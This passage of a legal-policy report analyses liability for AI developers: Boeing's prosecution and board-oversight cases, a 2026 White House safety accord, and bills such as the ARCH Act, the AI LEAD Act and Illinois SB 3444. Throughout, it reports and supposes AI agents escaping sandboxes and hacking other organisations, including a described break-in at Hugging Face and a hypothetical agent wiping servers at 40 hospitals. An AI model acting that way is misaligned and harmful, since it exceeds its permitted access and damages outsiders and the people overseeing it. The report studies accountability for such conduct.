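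The comparison with Park is less persuasive when nobody knows how to fix the problem. Park could have had the warehouse cleaned, but an executive cannot make a very capable model reliably safe by ordering engineers to do it. A defence of powerlessness might then excuse nearly everyone, unless the offence covered things executives can control, such as whether monitoring is on and who may restart a test. A legislature could also require each developer to name in advance the person with authority over these decisions. Britain has had a similar rule for senior bankers since 2016.

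### Boeing's deferred prosecution

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors charge a company but promise to drop the case if it pays a penalty and keeps to the agreement's terms for a fixed period. American prosecutors have used such agreements much more since 2002, when a conviction put the accounting firm Arthur Andersen out of business and thousands of uninvolved employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction after the firm had collapsed.

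The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by misleading it about flight software, not with building a dangerous aircraft. Under a three-year agreement, Boeing promised $2.5 billion, but more than two-thirds of it was compensation for its airline customers, according to Jaeger. The department did not require an independent monitor because it had concluded that the concealment was the work of particular individuals and not pervasive in the company, as PubKGroup explains. That finding has little bearing on the gaps in oversight that Zurn described eight months later. Prosecutors charged only one of those individuals, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

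On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and offered an agreement not to prosecute, as Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports. O'Connor approved the dismissal of the charge because he thought he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

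Some families asked an appeals court to revive the case and lost in March 2026. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had rejected their 2023 challenge as premature and then ruled that this one came too late. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 other families had supported the deal, and prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted the company, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

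The table lists the main payments from Boeing's criminal case, the shareholders' suit and a 2022 settlement with the SEC over misleading statements to investors.

| Payment | Amount | Who paid | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty, 2021 | $243.6m | Boeing | The government |
| Compensation, 2021 | $1.77bn | Boeing | Airlines |
| Compensation, 2021 | $500m | Boeing | Victims' families |
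| Shareholders' suit, 2022 | $237.5m | Directors' and officers' insurers | Boeing, less lawyers' fees |
| SEC settlement, 2022 | $200m | Boeing | A fund for investors |
| SEC settlement, 2022 | $1m | Muilenburg | The same fund |
| Fine, 2025 | $243.6m | Boeing | The government |
| Compensation, 2025 | $444.5m | Boeing | Victims' families |
| Safety and compliance work, 2025 | $455m | Boeing | Spent within Boeing |

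Muilenburg's $1 million is the only payment in the table that came from an executive, and it was less than 2% of what he took with him when he left.

Boeing had broken promises to improve before. In 2015 it paid the FAA $12 million and agreed to a five-year programme of improvements, with up to $24 million more to pay if it fell short. In February 2021 the FAA announced $6.6 million in further penalties and settlement costs. Boeing is not unusual. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's major criminal settlements with companies involved a company that had settled with it before. This doesn't prove that the agreements fail, because very large companies have more opportunities to break the law and nobody knows how they would have behaved after a conviction. Brandon Garrett found that in about two-thirds of such cases between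 2001 and 2014, prosecutors charged no individuals, including executives.

Prosecutors would probably offer a frontier developer an agreement of this kind, especially if the government depended on its models. The agreement could be useful if it gave an independent monitor inside the company authority to examine unreleased models. But prosecutors would first need a crime to charge. They could charge the developer with lying to a federal agency, as in the Boeing case, which is much easier to prove than intent to break into a particular computer.

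### Whether safety is mission critical for an AI board

Nearly all of an AI developer's products depend on the same few models, so a failure to control those models could shut down the whole business, as listeria did at Blue Bell. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release in September 2026 because of such failures. A director would find it hard to argue that controlling the models was a minor operational matter.

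Directors may escape liability for poor oversight even when the risk was mission critical. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. He accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the company, but no law had required the precautions it lacked, and he saw no bad faith. Delaware judges are more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring a legal duty than for misjudging a business risk.

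A frontier developer has clearer legal duties than SolarWinds had. SB 53 requires the company to follow its safety framework, so a board that never asked whether it was doing so would look more like Blue Bell's board than SolarWinds's. A developer whose agents break into other companies may also be breaking the law itself, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of a crime.

OpenAI has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024, so shareholders could hardly claim that the board made no attempt at oversight. They would have to show that the committee knew about the June alert or the July takeover and deliberately did nothing. If the committee heard about neither, the directors would probably escape liability, although an executive below them might not. In 2023 a Delaware court held that executives also have a duty to pass serious warnings upwards, and exculpation clauses don't protect them from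 claims by the company itself. But the board normally decides whether to bring those claims, which is why Zurn dismissed the ones against Boeing's executives.

Such a suit covers the company's loss, not the public's. Hugging Face hasn't sued, so the break-in has cost OpenAI fairly little, and its directors could owe only part of that. The duty of oversight is therefore a stronger check when other laws make the developer pay for harm to outsiders. The duty may also help when a developer goes bankrupt, because a trustee can pursue the directors and their insurers on behalf of creditors, including people the company has injured.

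### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, this requirement does not create a duty to members of the public, so they cannot sue to enforce it.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. For a private company worth $900 billion, 2% would be $18 billion. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, so going public made it much easier to bring such a claim. An ordinary oversight claim probably doesn't have to meet these thresholds.

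A shareholder who sued over the balance could seek an order to change the company's conduct but would struggle to get damages. Unless the company's charter says otherwise, directors with no conflict of interest do not act in bad faith merely by striking the balance badly, so an exculpation clause can protect them from paying damages.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also hold OpenAI's directors to their duties. They supervise the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as a charity, and the foundation appoints the company's directors and received about a quarter of its shares in the 2025 reorganisation. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security. That commitment is definite enough for them to enforce, whereas a duty to balance several interests can justify almost any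 decision.

### The White House Accord as evidence

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

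The accord asks for four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are each to check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee is to receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces this wording. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't choose the auditor or prescribe the tests.

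A company that carries out the accord will create the kind of record that was missing at Boeing, although the accord gives nobody a new right to sue. If an auditor tells the committee in March that agents can escape from a sandbox, and one escapes in June before the company has changed anything, shareholders can argue that the directors ignored a warning. The auditor's report would be a formal board paper, which shareholders can still ask to inspect under the narrower Delaware law. An injured outsider could seek the same report in discovery, though the company might try to keep it confidential by having lawyers commission it.

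A company that signed the accord and then did nothing would also find it awkward to say later that its board had no reason to think about the controls, because the text describes them as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". Zurn used Boeing's public claims about oversight in much the same way. In a negligence case, the accord could help show what precautions the industry itself thought reasonable. If a company falsely told the public that it was following the accord, a regulator might call that deceptive.

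Courts may give the accord less weight than this, because it has no deadlines and judges often treat broad promises about safety as too vague to rely on. Chief executives can also sign a document without their boards having considered it. A claimant would have a stronger case with a board resolution that adopted the accord and set dates for the first reports.

### Cautious directors and paper compliance

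Personal liability might drive away the people a dangerous company needs. A cautious engineer invited to join an AI developer's board may decline for fear of being sued over a disaster she could not prevent, and the seat may go to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Something like this happened in the mid-1980s, when a Delaware ruling against careless directors and a steep rise in insurance premiums made boards harder to fill. Delaware responded by allowing exculpation clauses.

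The present duty of oversight gives that engineer little reason to refuse. She is liable only for bad faith, insurance pays for nearly all settlements, and asking questions about safety is her best defence. The objection is stronger against a responsible-officer offence, because nobody can insure against prison. A narrow offence, limited to controls the executive had clear authority to switch on, would worry a careful executive much less than liability for any catastrophe.

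Paper compliance is a harder problem, because under *Marchand* and the Boeing case a board gets credit for having a committee, a schedule and minutes, all of which a company can produce without becoming safer. Zurn did not count slogans about safety, or the fact that regulators had certified the aircraft. But she was deciding whether Boeing's directors had tried at all, and a board that listened to a reassuring safety presentation every quarter might well have satisfied her. Boeing's safety committee had existed for more than four years when the panel blew off the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

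Defenders of oversight liability can answer that a committee at least gives people somewhere to send bad news, and that a director who has received it can no longer claim ignorance. That works only if someone other than management can send it. Muilenburg chose what Boeing's directors heard, and he told them repeatedly that the aircraft was safe. An auditor who reports directly to the committee, as the accord proposes, would make this filtering harder. The committee could also test the system by sending a false alarm through it and timing how long it takes to arrive.

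## Laws that would widen or narrow developers' liability

Legislatures could change many of the rules that hinder someone in Hugging Face's position. Since 2025, American politicians, campaigners and AI companies have drafted some laws that would make it easier to sue developers and others that would make it harder. The tables compare the main ones, using the 2025 version of California's SB 813.

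| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard of fault | Harm threshold | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; some deployers | Negligence, plus strict liability for defects | None | Developers, from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial change |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act) | Frontier developers | Strict | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1bn of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Independent deployers, users, cloud companies and universities |
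| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | State product-liability law, with added tests for defects | None | Developers, if someone else's unforeseeable change caused the harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Lack of reasonable safeguards (developers); knowingly running an agent that recklessly does damage (operators) | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm other than hacking |
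| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers that miss its conditions | Intent or recklessness | Shield covers only harm of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage | Developers that publish safety reports |
| RISE Act | Professionals who use AI | Recklessness or misconduct, for developers | None | Developers that disclose how their systems work |
| California SB 813 | Developers without certification | Ordinary law | None | Developers of certified models |

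| Proposal | Remedy | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Damages, restitution, injunctions, civil penalties | Overrides only conflicting law; states may go further | In the Senate since September 2025; not enacted |
| ARCH Act | Damages, injunctions, civil penalties | Adds to existing claims | Model text for states, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Damages under state law | Adds to existing claims | Model text for states, July 2026 |
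| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal penalties, damages, injunctions | Extends federal hacking law | Announced October 2026; not enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Blocks claims | Narrows Illinois law | Not enacted; Illinois adopted SB 315 instead |
| RISE Act | Blocks claims | Narrows state claims | In the Senate since June 2025; not enacted |
| California SB 813 | Gives developers a defence | Narrows California law | Governor signed an amended bill in 2026 |

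Any federal bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but a federal liability law will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

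Those votes may be hard to get. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and the White House has kept to voluntary measures. States may act first, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would make a developer liable to an injured person if it took too little care over the system's design, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about the system, or distributed it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Only the last of these grounds is strict liability. Someone who challenges the design would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

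Much of the bill is ordinary product-liability law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses. But the bill would settle whether software is a product, and it would define harm to include financial injury, reputational injury and emotional distress. A customer cheated by an AI sales agent could then sue the developer, which is difficult today.

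The bill would help Hugging Face much less than Hawley's speeches suggest. It gives the right to sue to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, but not to companies, although its findings mention harm to businesses. Its tests for a defective product also apply to the system as it was when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI had done neither with its prototype.

Deployers, such as hospitals, get some protection. A court must dismiss a hospital from a lawsuit over a faulty AI system if the developer is in the case and can pay, unless the hospital substantially altered the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital can owe whatever the developer would have owed. This gives victims someone to sue after a bankruptcy like Character's, and gives hospitals a reason to check a supplier's finances before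 they buy. The drafting is confused about cases where both are at fault. It makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but joint and several liability normally means that each owes the whole sum.

The bill's definition of an AI system covers software that uses almost any "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make decisions, so it might include a payroll program developed by a company with five employees. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier, which could be unfair to companies that relied on the old rules.

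Durbin did not seek re-election and leaves the Senate in January, so Hawley will need a new partner. Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar liability rules in a nearly 300-page draft bill in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Her draft would also override some state AI laws.

### The strict-liability bill, clause by clause

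The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. The stricter one, by Alex Tsalidis, is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act).

**Who pays (section 3).** The bill covers companies that control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A legislature could choose a different threshold. A parent company is liable only if it has day-to-day authority over developing, training, testing or releasing models. As under *Bestfoods*, a parent could own a thinly funded laboratory, leave the technical decisions to it and risk only the money it invested.

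**For what harm (section 3).** Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or from a single developer's models over twelve months, so a chatbot that caused 100 separate suicides in a year would qualify. Disruption of critical infrastructure has no minimum cost, but it must be "significant", and courts would have to decide what that means. Below the thresholds, victims have only their existing claims, and the family of the first person to die might not know for months whether the bill applied.

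**No blaming the model (section 4).** A developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

Section 5 of the bill imposes strict liability by classing the development, training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. That would end the argument over whether AI is "in common usage", which might otherwise take years of appeals to resolve. The bill covers internal models as well as products. Victims would still have to prove that a particular developer's model caused the harm.

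Liability is joint and several among all the frontier developers that contributed to the model. Suppose one company builds a base model, another trains it further, and the model then causes $3 billion of harm. A court finds the second company 80% responsible, but that company has only $500 million. The victims can collect the full $3 billion from the first company, which can recover at most $500 million from the second. The first company therefore pays at least $2.5 billion, although its own share was $600 million.

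**Open-weight releases (section 5(d)).** A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that follow within five years, including those caused by models that other people derive from it. The bill's general rule has no time limit and doesn't require the harm to be foreseeable, so a court would have to decide whether this clause adds to the general rule or limits it. If it limits the rule, a company that publishes its model's weights would have more protection than one that keeps them on its own servers. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

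Section 6 exempts independent deployers, distributors, cloud companies, ordinary users and universities from liability under the bill. This resembles nuclear liability law, which channels liability to reactor operators, except that the parties exempt under the bill remain liable under other laws. A power company would therefore still have a reason to test an agent before letting it control the company's network.

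**Enforcement and indemnities (section 7).** Victims can sue individually or as a class, and contracts can't force them into arbitration. The state attorney general can seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill also cancels indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's liability, so a developer could not make a customer pay for its liability under the bill.

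Read literally, the bar on indemnities would also cancel the developer's liability insurance, because it applies to any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one. This is surely unintended, but a legislature would need to add an exception for insurance. Otherwise, victims could collect only from the developer's own assets.

**Existing law (section 8).** All other claims survive, including claims for negligence and defective products.

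The ARCH Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets, and it provides no punitive damages for near misses. OpenAI would have owed nothing under the Act for the Hugging Face break-in unless a court considered the break-in a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. After a $500 billion disaster, victims would have a strong legal claim, but the company couldn't pay. The Act would work best for harms of perhaps $1 billion to $50 billion, which are large enough to qualify and small enough for a leading developer to pay for.

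### Defects, hacking and injured strangers

The institute's second bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, also by Tsalidis, sets no minimum level of harm. It treats a frontier model as a product, the model's output as part of that product, and the developer as the manufacturer. A family like the Raines would not have to separate harm caused by ChatGPT's design from harm caused by its words, though OpenAI would probably argue that the constitutional protection of speech limits a state's power to impose such liability.

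The bill keeps each state's existing tests for a defect but lists more factors for courts to consider. One is whether a person could have stopped the model before it did the damage, so a shutdown switch that nobody could have used in time would not protect the developer from liability. Courts would also consider how well the company tested its controls in realistic conditions and how it handled earlier reports of problems.

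The bill requires developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If they can't produce them, the court may assume that the missing records were unfavourable. These records are much closer to the technical evidence claimants need than anything California's SB 53 requires. However, the bill leaves the rest of state product-liability law in place, so an escaped internal prototype might still fall outside that law because nobody has sold it.

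The developer avoids liability if it proves that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning extra training for a particular purpose, doesn't count as such a change. A developer that publishes a model whose safeguards are easy to remove would struggle to show that their removal was unforeseeable.

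The product-liability bill also defines "frontier developer" more broadly than the ARCH Act does. Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer must both have used a huge amount of computing and control a frontier model. The bill requires only one of the two, so a small company with a capable model could count as a frontier developer.

Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act fits the Hugging Face break-in better. MeriTalk reports that the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A company running hacking tests could not deny knowing this, so the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop the conduct.

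Hawley argues that companies should pay for any damage they cause, but his bill makes them pay only if they were careless or reckless. Murphy says that executives could also go to prison under the bill. Imprisoning someone for failing to foresee how an AI agent would behave is much harder to justify than civil liability for carelessness, which is ordinary law. The prison provision may lead some legislators to vote against the bill.

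Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. Existing law serves this group worst. The draft is not yet law, but Trahan's party will control the House from January.

### Shields for developers

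Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected developers from liability for the largest harms if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, the public would have learned more about dangerous models. Companies would also have known in advance what the law required of them.

That certainty greatly weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a developer can get the shield by publishing a report, which costs far less than making a model safe. In the earlier example, a $4 million precaution halves the chance of a $1 billion accident. A developer with a shield would save nothing by taking that precaution, as long as skipping it was no worse than careless. The shield also applied only above a threshold of harm, so a careless developer could owe $900 million for a $900 million accident and nothing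 for one twice as large.

Illinois instead enacted a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). An audit that criticises those practices could become useful evidence in a negligence case.

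Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would hold doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals who use AI liable for mistakes in their work, and would protect the AI's developer from liability if it had disclosed how its system worked. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports that the bill excludes self-driving vehicles and developers who act recklessly.

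American courts apply a similar rule to prescription drugs, under which the manufacturer warns the doctor and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. The rule makes sense when the professional can check the work. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but a radiologist may have no way of knowing why a model missed a tumour. If the developer is immune and the radiologist was careful, the patient gets nothing from either. Lummis leaves the Senate in January, so the bill will need a new sponsor and will have to be reintroduced.

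Under the first version of California's SB 813, the state attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Expert certifiers might keep up with the technology better than a legislature can. But developers would have chosen their certifier, and certifiers that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient.

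Legislators amended SB 813 before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) lists it with AB 1405 among the AI laws California enacted this year. A developer could rely on the defence in the 2025 version only if it remains in the enacted text.

### What a federal law would do to state claims

Most claims against developers arise under state law, which Congress can override. The wording of each preemption bill would determine how much of that law survives.

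Trahan and a Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, released a discussion draft of a federal AI law in June 2026. Hendrix (*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026) explains that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have kept generally applicable laws and states' power over models once they are in use. Trahan and Obernolte introduced their FRONTIER Act in the House that summer.

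Negligence law applies to all kinds of activity, so ordinary negligence claims would survive wording like that of the June draft. The ARCH Act probably would not survive in full, because it applies specifically to the development and training of frontier models. A state might still be able to apply the Act to models in public use, but for an agent that escaped from an internal test, it would have only general rules such as negligence law.

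Some cases would be hard to classify. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), Florida relies on consumer-protection law, which applies generally. OpenAI could argue that an order limiting which models it can develop regulates development, whatever law the state sues under.

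Federal duties would replace the state rules for developers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, enforced through civil penalties and injunctions. The penalties would not compensate victims, but someone suing for negligence could cite a developer's breach of a federal duty as evidence of carelessness.

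The elections have changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects and may change its text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Under the rewritten bill, a state could adopt the ARCH Act, because it would be stricter than the federal law.

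Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those laws create duties to regulators and the public rather than grounds for an injury claim, so if this description is accurate, people could still sue for negligence. They might no longer be able to cite a breach of California's reporting rules as evidence, but they might be able to cite a breach of the new federal duties instead.

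Anthropic's draft would also allow the government to ask a judge to block a model, but only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

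### Contracts that pass the cost to customers

While legislators debate, developers are already using contracts to allocate the cost of accidents. Kim (2026) expects the most common rules for AI agents in the near term to be terms of service that companies write by themselves.

These terms usually limit what a customer can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 set the limit at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous year. Terms can also make the customer responsible for what the system does. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI companies, which it doesn't name, as making the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

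Some contracts go further and require the customer to indemnify the vendor. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* describes terms from the software company Splunk that appear to make customers cover claims arising from their misuse or poor supervision of its AI features. Such clauses may be recent. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* found that most of the contracts the firm reviewed contained only standard disclaimers and that few dealt with the particular risks of agents.

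Suppose a clinic pays $200,000 a year for an AI agent. The contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees and requires the clinic to reimburse the developer for any claim by an outsider. The agent breaks into a pharmacy's computers and does $10 million of damage. The pharmacy never signed the contract, so it can sue the developer for the full $10 million if existing law gives it a claim. The developer can then demand reimbursement from the clinic.

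An indemnity therefore changes who ultimately pays but does not reduce what the stranger can claim. If the clinic has only $1 million, the developer must pay the other $9 million. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, says that agreements between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators".

Indemnities still weaken deterrence, because a developer that expects a solvent customer to reimburse it has less reason to make the agent safe, and the customer can't retrain the model. Large customers can refuse such terms or negotiate a lower price, but small ones usually have to accept them. Both of the institute's model bills cancel these indemnities. The AI LEAD Act bars contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, but it is less clear that this covers indemnities.

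### A $2 billion hospital outage

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's internal hacking test and gets into software that 40 Illinois hospitals share. It wipes servers and scanners so thoroughly that the hospitals have to spend $1.2 billion replacing them. Patients suffer $200 million of harm, including 12 deaths. Clinics that depend on the hospitals lose $600 million in income, although their own equipment still works. The developer has $50 billion in assets and has published all its safety reports.

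If Illinois had adopted the ARCH Act, it would cover this case because the property damage exceeds $1 billion. The hospitals and patients would have to prove that the developer's agent caused the outage, but not that anyone was careless. The developer would owe them $1.4 billion. It is less certain that the clinics could recover their $600 million, because the bill doesn't specify which kinds of loss it covers.

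The hospitals might have a weaker case if the agent had only locked their computers for a week. If that caused little property damage and fewer than 100 deaths, the victims would have to argue that losing 40 hospitals was a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. They would probably succeed, but the developer would have a reason to appeal.

The developer clearly knew that its agent could hack, since that was the purpose of the test, but under the AI Agent Accountability Act the victims would still have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable. They would probably win if the developer had turned off guardrails and ignored an earlier escape, but would probably lose if a skilled team had built a careful sandbox and the agent had found a flaw that nobody knew about. The clinics would have a better chance of compensation than in a negligence case, because federal hacking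 law already lets victims recover some purely financial losses.

SB 3444 would protect the developer from liability unless it had acted recklessly. Liability for the whole $2 billion would depend on whether a court considered the missing safeguards careless or reckless, a distinction that juries often find hard to make.

| What the developer did | ARCH Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | SB 3444 |
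|---|---|---|---|
| Took every reasonable precaution | $1.4bn to $2bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| Was careless | $1.4bn to $2bn | Up to $2bn | Nothing |
| Was reckless | $1.4bn to $2bn | Up to $2bn, and possible prosecution | Whatever ordinary law allows |

The $2 billion loss falls on someone under every rule. Where the table shows no liability, the loss stays with the hospitals, clinics, patients and their insurers, and probably with taxpayers if hospitals begin to close.

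### Innovation, small companies, open models and China

Supporters of wider liability argue mainly that the threat of damages deters carelessness. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley made this argument at the September hearing. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project made it in support of the AI LEAD Act in FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The American Association for Justice also supports the bill. It represents trial lawyers, who would earn fees from the new claims.

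Opponents fear that the same threat will stop useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Nobody has measured the effect of liability on AI development, but economists have studied its effects on other industries.

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with moderate liability costs did more research on their products than those with low costs. Research fell only where the costs were very high. Liability can therefore encourage innovation as well as discourage it.

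The cost of lawsuits can drive suppliers out of a market even when they win, as happened with medical implants. In the 1980s, a small firm called Vitek sold jaw implants that broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them was expensive, and large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in a 2022 article that patents for new implants then fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Congress gave the suppliers special protection from liability in 1998.

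A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses is in a position similar to DuPont's. If it has to pay whenever a bankrupt customer misuses the model, it may stop supplying hospitals or small companies. This is good evidence against making developers strictly liable for everything people do with their models, but much weaker evidence against liability for an agent that escapes from the developer's own test, since no customer is involved.

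Relief from liability can improve safety. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents in the affected aircraft fell by more than a tenth, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. People who choose to use an AI agent might also take more care if they couldn't sue its developer, but hospitals that have never dealt with the developer have no control over how the developer runs its tests.

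The largest developers could afford the sums in the hospital example. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $2 billion outage has an expected cost of $20 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion and would hardly slow it down. The same risk would be ruinous for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, at least if it had to insure against it.

The ARCH Act's computing threshold largely exempts small companies. The AI LEAD Act has no such limit, so a five-person firm could have to defend itself against the same kinds of claims as Google. Even if it wins, it may spend more on lawyers than it can afford. But exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because Character was small for its industry and five families had claims against it. Requiring small companies to carry modest insurance would be better than giving them full immunity or leaving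 them uninsured against claims for more than they own.

Publishers of open models have more reason to worry about liability, because they can't recall a model once it is out and they receive little of the benefit. Thousands of researchers and small companies may build on a model, but the publisher would pay for a catastrophe caused by any one of them. But only the publisher can decide whether to release the weights, and after that nobody can prevent their misuse. Liability for foreseeable catastrophes gives the publisher a reason to test thoroughly before release. It would be fairer to reduce that liability where the publisher could show that the model added little to what criminals could already do with other tools.

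Many Republicans worry most about China, arguing that American developers will fall behind if they have to pay for harms that their Chinese competitors can ignore. On paper, the proposals treat American and Chinese developers alike. The ARCH Act would cover harm to a state's residents wherever the developer is, and the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American resident to accept legal papers.

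A court could make a Chinese company pay damages if it sells AI services in America, because it has customers and perhaps assets there. A company that only publishes weights online may have nothing in the country to seize. An American publisher would then bear a cost that its Chinese competitor could avoid, and American users could switch to the Chinese model without becoming any safer. This is a reason for some caution about strict liability for open models. It has little bearing on liability for break-ins, because immunity for damaging American hospitals wouldn't make an American company more competitive.
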